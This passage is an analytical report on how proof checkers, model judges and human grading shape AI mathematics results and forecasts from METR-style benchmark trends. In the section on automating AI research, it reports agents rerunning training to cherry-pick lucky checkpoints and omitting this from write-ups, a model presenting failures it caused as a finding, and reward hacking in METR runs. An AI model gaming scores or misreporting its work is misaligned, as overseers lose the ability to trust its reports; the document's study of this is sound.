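A formal translation of an open problem can't be tested against a known answer, and the original wording may be ambiguous. Problem 741 in Thomas Bloom's online catalogue of Paul Erdős's problems asks about the "density" of a set, a word with several technical meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and that it remains open under a third.

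Researchers have found ways to reduce this risk. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which need only elementary operations rather than long chains of definitions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a library of open problems stated in Lean, includes easier variants of the problems. If someone disproves a variant that mathematicians know to be true, one of the definitions is probably wrong. An expert still has to read the statement and decide whether it is the right one.

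### What experts found in proofs written in words

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an agent that writes and checks proofs in natural language, on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia's built-in verifier, also a language model, passed 212 answers as potentially correct, and that mathematicians were able to reach a verdict on 200 of them.

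| Experts' verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős didn't intend | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The experts accepted 63 proofs as mathematically correct, but only 13 as answers to the real problem. Eight of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. The other five solutions seemed to be new, but three covered only part of a problem, and the researchers thought none of the five was worth a paper on its own.

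Aletheia's verifier passed at least 22% of the wrong answers. The rate is 22% if all 488 answers it did not pass were wrong, and higher if some were right. Correct answers were so rare that most of the answers that passed were wrong, as the formula for choosing among attempts predicts.

A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 flawed answers. If Aletheia had written the other 63 in Lean, using the same readings of the problems, all of them would have passed, and 50 would still have answered the wrong question. Nobody had given Aletheia the website's definitions, so a better prompt would probably have prevented some of those misreadings. It wouldn't have helped with problem 75, where the website had accurately copied Erdős's flawed wording.

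These results are a year old, and models appear to do better in newer tests graded by human referees. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, whose problems come from mathematicians' own research and already have short, unpublished proofs. In its second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems. Thirty experts reviewed the 39 submissions double-blind, with two or three referees for each. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

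That figure comes from taking the best of four systems, so it probably overstates what any one of them would achieve. The referees also judged novelty, exposition and citations, and could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. Refereeing suits problems that are hard to state in Lean, but the verdicts are partly subjective, and experts must repeat the work for each new system. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in the first round, a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's solutions, and experts judged about five from an OpenAI model correct.

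### Using a model to check the proof

Because experts are scarce, several groups have tried to make models better at checking proofs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested the open-weight model Qwen3-30B on 204 competition proofs that human graders had already marked correct or incorrect. Each verdict was a majority vote over five judgements. With a general-purpose prompt, the model accepted almost every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A stricter prompt raised that to 58%, but the model then rejected 13% of the correct proofs.

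They also trained the model to agree with human graders. With a third prompt, training raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 23% to 54%. On a second set, where half the solutions had the right final answer, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the noise.

These figures imply that training cut the judge's false-pass rate on the second set from about 44% to 10%, but also cut the share of right-answer solutions it accepted from 67% to 17%. The judge had become much stricter but not much better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Some solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so not all of the right-answer solutions it rejected were rejected by mistake. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect the judge had learned to detect poor presentation, such as missing justifications, more than faulty mathematics.

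A judge can do surprisingly well without checking the mathematics. On another set of proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that marked a proof right only if it contained a row of three hyphens and the problem did not contain the word "triangle". The rule agreed with the human graders 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 did. It worked because models tend to get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, used hyphens to separate sections.

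Shao and colleagues put much more effort into training a verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2. Experts scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier earned a reward for matching their scores. But it could give a flawed proof the right score while reporting flaws that weren't there. So they trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real, and made the verifier's reward also depend on the second model's assessment.

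They then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. When they asked that model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find errors. So they also rewarded the model for assessing its own work accurately. By the end of training, one model could both write and check proofs.

On the hardest problems, the harness started with 64 proofs and ran 64 checks on each. It revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Experts who graded the final proofs found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90.

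Repeated checks can make a weak verifier much stronger. If each check has a 10% chance of spotting a particular error, and the checks are independent, the error survives all 64 only about once in 850 times. Repeating checks also increases false fails, because a correct proof that each check wrongly faults 1% of the time would pass all 64 only about half the time. Repetition doesn't help with errors that every check misses. In these contests, every problem the model fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks, which is encouraging, but 24 problems are too few to measure a small false-pass rate.

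Feedback from a model may help more than choosing among finished proofs. *Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (Bateni, Lattanzi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Huang and Yang on the same IMO problems. Choosing the best of 32 attempts gave leading models scores between 32% and 38%, while a harness that repeatedly checked and revised the proofs solved five of the six problems. The harness could repair a nearly correct proof instead of only selecting or rejecting it.

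The table compares how often something was wrong after a proof had passed.

| Verifier and problems | What was wrong | Share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, competition problems translated by open-weight models | The formal statement | At least 12% |
| Qwen3-30B with a strict prompt, competition proofs | The proof | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B with a general prompt, competition proofs | The proof | 82% |
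| Aletheia's verifier, Erdős problems | The proof | 68.5% |
| Aletheia's verifier, Erdős problems | The proof or the reading of the problem | 93.5% |

The differences between rows come partly from the problems. Correct proofs were scarce in both the competition set and the Erdős set, so even a fairly good judge would have passed many wrong ones. The kinds of error also differ, and those that remain after a Lean check are usually easier to find because an expert can check a one-line formal statement much faster than a ten-page proof.

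### Open problems with a proof checker

Most benchmarks of open problems avoid proofs. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), for instance, uses problems whose answers a program can test, such as a formula or a construction that nobody has found yet. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that this rules out the vast majority of open problems, which ask for a proof of a general statement and involve no object to test. Even when there is an object to test, such as a formula, matching a numerical value is only evidence that the formula is right. The object may also not exist, and then no answer can pass. The makers of one such benchmark estimate that 10% to 40% of its problems are unsolvable.

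FrontierMath Erdős uses formal proofs instead. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his website, all of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. He also reviewed the formal statements that a model had translated for the benchmark. Each agent got one attempt to prove each conjecture or its negation, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had Lean, algebra software and 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access.

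OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and the older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, settled none. Astra's result is unlikely to be luck, because when Adamczewski and Bloom ran it again on the same two conjectures, it settled them in ten attempts out of ten, never spending more than $300. All five models had the same proof checker and harness, so the difference almost certainly comes from the model.

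The extra attempts also show where a proof checker helps. With larger budgets in some runs, Astra settled three more conjectures, one in two of four attempts and the others in one of three. For those last two, Lean turned one success in three into a certain result, because nobody had to work out which attempt was right. But Astra also made 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures, between two and five at each, and settled none. A perfect verifier couldn't help there, because there was no correct formal proof to find. (Astra may have had correct arguments that it couldn't write in Lean.)

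The rest of the harness seems to have mattered less. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their agents persistent memory, the ability to delegate to other agents, and the library of papers, even though *OEIS Open* had found that neither the more elaborate harness nor the papers improved on a basic agent with minimal tools.

### The results of 2026

The most famous results of the year came from outside these benchmarks. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid at rest to unlimited speed in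 a finite time, so the equations can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known problem in mathematics.

After the agents had finished, GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one they ran on, spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. This final check confirmed that the proof was correct but didn't help the agents find it. The agents could run code, so they may have checked parts of the argument as they worked.

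The harness and the people running it also contributed. The agents worked in groups and exchanged 2.7 million messages about the problem. When a smaller group solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI's researchers moved agents from other Millennium problems to this one and gave them that solution. They also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. Nobody has published a comparison with the same model working alone, so it is unknown how much the harness and the researchers helped.

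Other results needed far less machinery. In August, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000, and the Lean proofs came afterwards. In October, OpenAI released 372 more results from an unreleased model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company saying that almost all of them came from a single agent given a single prompt. An elaborate harness is therefore unlikely to explain those results.

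The October release also included a rough count of failures. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results cover about 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted. Within four days, it had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and at that point nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

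The verifier might deserve the credit for such results if AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can be easy to check. In July, Alpöge presented a counterexample he had found with Claude Fable 5 to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. Algebra software can confirm such a counterexample just by computing one determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output. With a test that quick and reliable, an agent could make a lot of progress by trial and error.

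The October results don't support this as a general explanation. Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results (21%), and some counterexamples also need long proofs, as the Navier–Stokes result did. So for most of the October results, the model had to produce a general argument, and no quick test could have guided it. But Lean can check general proofs too, so the low share of counterexamples is weak evidence about how much a proof checker helped during the search or in training.

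Better evidence comes from a system with no proof checker. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on about 3,800 open problems taken from research papers. The agents had no internet, code or other tools. One agent wrote proofs in words, another reviewed them, and shared notes carried useful ideas from round to round. The system marked 485 outputs as promising, and the researchers estimate that 214 of these were real solutions, or nearly 6% of the problems attempted.

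The estimate relies partly on model judges, though feedback from many of the source papers' authors suggests it is reasonable. For papers from one leading conference, Zámečník and colleagues counted only four solutions, which they had checked carefully and the papers' authors had confirmed, though for two of them the authors reviewed only the main idea. In the other three collections, they counted 210 of 444 promising outputs as solved. The failures included proofs of weaker statements, missing assumptions, invalid arguments and previously published results.

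Current models can therefore solve open problems with no external verifier during the run, which strongly supports giving them most of the credit for finding proofs. They deserve less credit for reliability, because slightly fewer than half of those 444 promising proofs were real solutions. The same two models settled none of the 68 Erdős conjectures, for which they had to write Lean proofs. This doesn't show that the Lean requirement held them back, because Bloom had picked problems that looked especially difficult.

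Simpler checks can still help someone who has neither Lean nor an expert. In *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), Padhi, whose mathematical education included only one university course in calculus, describes solving the problems with Claude, which wrote the proofs and the code. Padhi tested each step against numbers known from other sources. In one instance, five steps had each agreed with the one before, and a 20-line script then confirmed that the whole chain gave the right value in seven known cases. In another, a pattern held for five values in a row and failed at the sixth. Padhi believes that without these checks, Claude would have produced a confident and largely incorrect document. This is one person's experience with no controlled comparison, but it is consistent with the failure rates in the larger studies.

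Part of what looks like the verifier's contribution may also be knowledge the model already had. Two of the October solutions used a technique that the mathematician Roman Sauer had applied in earlier papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative" and notes how different the two problems were. A proof checker can confirm that the technique works on these problems, but the model had to think of trying it. It is unknown how far training with verifiers taught the model to make such connections.

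Most announcements leave out the information needed to divide the credit between the model and the proof checker. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not", and note that the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human guidance are often missing too. The studies that count failures each ran their agents only with a proof checker or only without one. A direct comparison would give one model the same conjectures twice, once with Lean available throughout and once with Lean available only after the agent had submitted a proof in words. Experts would have to grade these proofs, since a correct one that the model failed to translate into Lean would otherwise count as a failure.

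## What this means for forecasting AI progress

Forecasters often extend a benchmark trend to predict when agents will manage some kind of work. If verifiers account for part of the scores behind the trend, the forecast may hold only for work that has equally good verifiers. The best-known such trend is in METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate.

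METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that predicts the success rate from the task's length. If the curve crosses 50% at two hours, the agent has a two-hour horizon. The agent usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would.

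*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives the leading models' time horizons as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early in 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Turning such figures into a forecast requires a doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts it at 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days since 2023. METR's previous set of tasks gave 165.3 days for the same recent period, so the second figure is sensitive to the choice of tasks. Over three years, the time horizon would grow about 100-fold with a doubling time of 165.3 days and about 330-fold with one of 130.8 days.

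Even careful forecasts have fallen behind. The author of *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post, had worked out that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and had raised the forecast to 24 hours in case growth was speeding up. Opus 4.6 covered half of that distance by February. (The author doesn't take the 12 hours literally, since METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them.)

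### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score them against clear criteria. The people whose times set the human baseline start with little background, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced employee would often need less time.

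Automatic scoring also needs to be checked. METR searches the runs for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting the scoring, and human reviewers decide which results to change. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate. Without that review, the published horizons would be too long, and the error would be largest for the longest tasks, which matter most to a forecast.

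The larger objection is that the tasks are unrepresentative. For a task to get into such a benchmark, somebody must turn its goal into something a program can check, and in ordinary work that is often a large part of the job. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise objects that AI research benchmarks are limited to narrow, verifiable tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, found a milder form of the problem in three benchmarks built around paid digital work. They expect scores to rise with real usefulness, but the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that high scores wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job.

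METR agrees with much of this. It reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of having a program score it. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### A fixed delay or a different slope

Doing worse on ordinary work doesn't by itself make a trend useless. If the horizon on ordinary work is always the same fraction of the horizon on METR's tasks, both double at the same rate, and ordinary work reaches any given length later by a fixed time:

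delay = doubling time × log₂(horizon on METR's tasks / horizon on ordinary work)

METR's maintainer study suggests how large the fraction is. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 6.25 times as long when tests decided success as when maintainers did, a gap of 2.6 doublings. That gap delays a forecast by 346 days if horizons double every 130.8 days, or by 17 months if they double every 196.5 days. Even a ratio of 100 would delay it by only 2.4 years at the faster rate. Someone who expected agents to do month-long projects in 2028 would have to move the date to 2030, a real correction that doesn't change the general picture.

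If the horizon on ordinary work also doubles more slowly, the gap keeps widening. The table starts with a 12-hour horizon on checkable tasks and shows how many years pass before agents complete longer tasks half the time. The middle column applies the ratio of 6.25, and the last column also lengthens the doubling time from 131 to 262 days.

| Length of task | Checkable tasks | Ordinary work, same slope | Ordinary work, half the slope |
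|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 1.4 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 2.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

With equal slopes, ordinary work is always about a year behind. With half the slope, it is 2.5 years behind for week-long tasks and 4.5 years behind for year-long ones. These figures are illustrations rather than predictions, partly because the starting point is uncertain. According to Metavert, METR's risk report of May 2026 put the public frontier at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours. At the faster doubling time, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take about 15 months, which is longer than the whole delay in the middle column.

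There is little evidence on whether the trends have the same slope. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels, which supports a fixed delay. But plotting a trend requires scored tasks, so fields with no verifier are the most likely to be missing from this evidence. METR's comparison of test scores with maintainers' decisions gave some sign of different slopes but was too noisy to establish them.

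There is also a reason to expect the slopes to differ. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on its multi-benchmark index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Much of that training needs a verifier, so the acceleration may be partly confined to tasks that have one. Ord and Anthropic disagree about this, and a trend measured on checkable tasks can't settle the question.

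A forecast can also go wrong by assuming that a recent growth rate will last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing, because developers will then be unable to scale up reinforcement learning as quickly.

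### Ten steps with and without a verifier

Suppose a job has ten steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any error ruins the result. The agent succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Now suppose a verifier catches four in five errors and the agent fixes every error caught. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the success rate rises to about 90% (0.99¹⁰). A forecaster who applied the 90% figure to similar work with no verifier would overestimate the success rate by about 30 percentage points.

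In the same example, the agent's horizon, the number of steps after which its success rate falls to 50%, is 13.5 steps without the verifier and 69 with it, about five times as long. A better model lengthens both horizons, but their ratio stays close to five as long as the verifier catches four errors in five. A verifier of constant quality therefore raises the level of the trend without changing its slope, and losing it sets the trend back by a fixed amount, about ten months at the recent doubling time.

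If verifiers improve over the period a forecaster studies, the slope of the trend changes. Raising the share of errors caught from 80% to 95% multiplies the horizon by about four, or two doublings, with no change in the model. The forecaster would probably credit those doublings to better models. Verifiers can also come to catch a smaller share of errors, because stronger models make subtler mistakes. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the measured trend would lose a doubling and understate the model's own improvement.

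### Whether reliability is keeping up

*Key Findings*, from a Princeton group, tracked models released over 24 months and found that accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately in highly structured settings and barely at all on open-ended tasks, even among the latest models. Reliability therefore seems to be improving faster on structured tasks than on open-ended ones, which is roughly the division that worries critics of benchmark trends.

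METR's data seem to show the reverse, with a constant delay between 50% and 80% reliability. Metavert reports an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours for the public frontier in early 2026, an eighth of the 50% horizon, and METR says the two have followed very similar trends. Closing that gap takes three doublings, so by this measure 80% reliability arrives about 13 months after 50% reliability.

Both findings can be right because they rest on different measures. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which agents succeed in 80% of runs, averaged over tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of tasks around that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent can therefore lengthen its 80% horizon by always solving more tasks, while remaining just as erratic on those it sometimes solves. The Princeton group measures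 consistency on the same task directly, along with other qualities, such as how well an agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. That ability has stagnated, and has got worse on some benchmarks.

The 50% or 80% trend is reasonable for forecasting how many tasks AI could do with a person checking the results. The Princeton results are more relevant to unsupervised work. They suggest a later date, but they cover too few benchmarks to estimate how much later.

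### AI research that a program can score

Some of the most dramatic forecasts predict that AI will speed up AI research. A defender of benchmark trends can argue that AI research, unlike market strategies, is often easy to verify. For example, a program can time a training run and measure a model's error on held-out text.

Agents have had success here. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that rewrote a piece of graphics-chip code used in AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, and beat the best human versions by more than 15%. It also describes the nanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, where contributors credited AI systems with helping on four recent improvements. People still made the deeper advances in the speedrun, including the training method Muon, which cut the time by 21%.

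A good verifier does not seem to be enough to speed up progress on problems like these. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for faster progress in seven long-running series, including nanoGPT, the chess program Stockfish and the theoretical complexity of matrix multiplication. As of August 2026, none showed a clear acceleration comparable to those in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. All seven have numerical scores, so the lack of a verifier can't be the reason. People had already spent years optimising some of these programs, which may leave less for agents to find.

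Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, more directly tested whether AI agents can invent new methods. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to devise a way of improving a model after its main training, and gave each agent 3,000 hours of GPU time. They compared the results with a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither agent had seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but this fell to 15% after accounting for how much the method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

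Both agents nevertheless reported better results than this. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that scored best by chance, which is another case of choosing among many attempts with an imperfect verifier. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns. Although the task had a numerical score, a person still had to read the records to find out whether the score reflected a real improvement.

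GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which were released later, had probably seen the paper in training but still couldn't match its results. Fable 5 couldn't either when Owen and Bye gave it the text. This suggests the agents struggle both to come up with an idea and to carry it out. This evidence covers only one technique, so it is better evidence of what these agents couldn't do in October 2026 than of how fast they are improving.

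Even if agents became excellent at the checkable part of research, the rest would limit the overall gain. Suppose checkable work takes up 70% of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster. The project then takes 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of the original time, so it goes 2.7 times as fast. If only half the work is checkable, it goes 1.8 times as fast. The calculation assumes that the other work stays the same, but researchers with very fast agents might well choose projects with more checkable work. Nobody has a good estimate of the checkable share.

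### Research and office work that people graded

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about how to control a language model's personality, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness, and each had $3,000 of model use and a deadline of five days, later extended to six. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission, scoring them from 1 to 6.

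They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and run hundreds of experiments with almost no help. But they discarded promising ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

A shortage of criticism doesn't explain the failure. The harness included a second model that reviewed each draft, and the agents also consulted outside AI reviewing tools. The built-in reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the experiments. A failed software test usually points to something specific to fix, while the complaint that a study's data are badly chosen may mean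 starting again. (Both papers were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.)

The reviewers may have been harsh, because they knew that an agent had written the papers and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The test also covered only two questions. When one of the questions was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the failures were similar, so a bad pairing of model and harness is a less likely explanation for them.

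Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators for predictions. The median respondent gave the agents a 30% chance of producing a paper worth at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents resolved all but one of the errors. These forecasters were too pessimistic about engineering, the part of research that gives clear feedback.

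Epoch AI has tried something similar with its own office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models against the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

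Models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and the report had the right sections would have passed this work.

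*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a second round in November, none of six recent models met the standard expected of staff on any task. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's benchmark index, so even the top score on the index didn't mean that a model could do this work to that standard.

The "none on any task" result is less conclusive than it sounds because Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task in the October round. Fable 5.1 could usually do that task acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates it. If evaluators drop each task once a model can do it, the score on the remaining tasks will always look bad.

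A task can also become automatable more suddenly than an average score such as 65% suggests. Suppose acceptable work must meet ten requirements, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 65%, about 1% of its work is acceptable. Raising the chance to 80% makes about 11% acceptable, and raising it to 95% makes about 60% acceptable. Real requirements aren't independent, but forecasters should still specify whether they are predicting the average score or the share of work that somebody could use without fixing it.

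### How much harnesses add to the trend

Part of any benchmark trend comes from better harnesses. METR chooses a suitable harness for each new model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, so its time horizons reflect progress in both models and harnesses. This is reasonable for measuring what the best available agents can do, but it doesn't show how fast the horizons would grow if harnesses stopped improving.

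The best estimate of how much harnesses matter comes from Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in 2026. In the strongest cases, moving a model from a general-purpose harness to a specialised one cut the cost of the same accuracy about a hundredfold. They estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so switching harnesses can reduce costs as much as two years of algorithmic progress. Harnesses also explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did.

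Those two years are an upper extreme and depend on a starting point that was weak for some tasks. Some models got worse or more expensive when they switched harnesses. The specialised harnesses may also suit their own benchmarks too closely to help elsewhere. More important for a forecast, Gundlach and colleagues say they lack the data to show how harnesses have improved over time. A hundredfold saving that a team can make only once brings a forecast forward by a fixed amount. Harnesses would have to keep improving every year to raise the forecast rate of progress.

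Gundlach and colleagues expect harnesses to remain important or become more important, but also consider that developers might soon settle on the best designs and have little left to gain. METR could test the harness's contribution directly with few extra resources. Whenever it measured a new model in a new harness, it could also run the new model in the old harness and the old model in the new one. After a few releases, comparing the four combinations would show how much of each doubling came from the harness.

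### What forecasters should record

Every point on a trend should come with a description of the harness, including its version and whether it changed at the same time as the model. Forecasters also need to know which verifiers the agent could use during the run. Programmers can normally run a project's existing tests but don't get feedback from the hidden tests, so time horizons measured with these two kinds of feedback shouldn't be plotted on the same trend line.

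The number of attempts and the way the counted attempt was chosen matter for the same reason. METR runs each task six times, but it treats the runs as separate measurements, so they don't inflate the result. If a developer let an agent make six attempts and submitted the one a verifier rated highest, the result would belong on a different curve from METR's.

The last item is the grading method, with an estimate of its errors where one exists. Evaluators could give each new model the same small sample of tasks, have people grade the work without knowing which model produced it, and compare their grades with the automatic scores. One such comparison would show how much to discount the automatic scores. Repeating it over several generations of models would show whether the discount is growing. If it is, a forecast for ordinary work needs a different curve rather than just an extra year.

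## Overseeing work that nothing can check automatically

Suppose a company asks an agent whether it may share customer records with a partner abroad. The agent writes a clear memo that cites the right law but overlooks an exception. No test catches the mistake, and the company may not learn of it until a regulator investigates, or may never learn of it. An agent's record on coding tasks is weak evidence of how often it will make such mistakes, because tests shaped its training and may have caught some of its coding mistakes before anyone counted them.

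*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes the hardest cases as tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Judging whether an advanced AI system is safe is one example, unlike recognising a bus in a photograph, where people agree on the answer even if they can't write down a rule for it. Developers can't let a possibly dangerous system cause serious harm to see whether it would, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests, and somebody has to judge what the results imply.

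### Asking a model to check its own work

The easiest verifier to set up is the model itself. Some early experiments seemed to show that models could correct their own mistakes, but Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) recounts the criticism that some of the earlier gains had depended on the answer key. If researchers use the key to stop a model revising once its answer is right, revision can fix wrong answers but can't spoil correct ones. For a user without the key, revision can also turn correct answers into wrong ones.

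In their own tests of five newer models, Stav and colleagues found that the benefit of self-checking depends on the task. It worked best where a simple program could have checked the answers. One such task was to assign true or false to each variable in a set so that every condition on a list was met, which is much harder than checking an answer. Asking the models to review their answers removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong.

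Self-checking can also hurt a good model more than a poor one. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open-weight models to revise their answers and counted how many changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, grade-school mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B, reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 35.0% | 35.0% |
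| Right answers spoiled | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy, in points | +25.5 | −1.1 |

The larger model repaired the same share of its wrong answers and spoiled a much smaller share of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell. If a is the initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers repaired and h the share of right answers spoiled, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah

At the larger model's rates, revision stops improving accuracy once about 87% of the first answers are right. Across all the models, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions and 10 of 28 on the mathematics questions.

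Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder for them to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors, because stronger models' errors are deeper. None of this evidence covers the newest frontier models, which often review their work before answering. This review may make them more accurate, but leaves fewer errors for a separate review to find.

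### Asking another model

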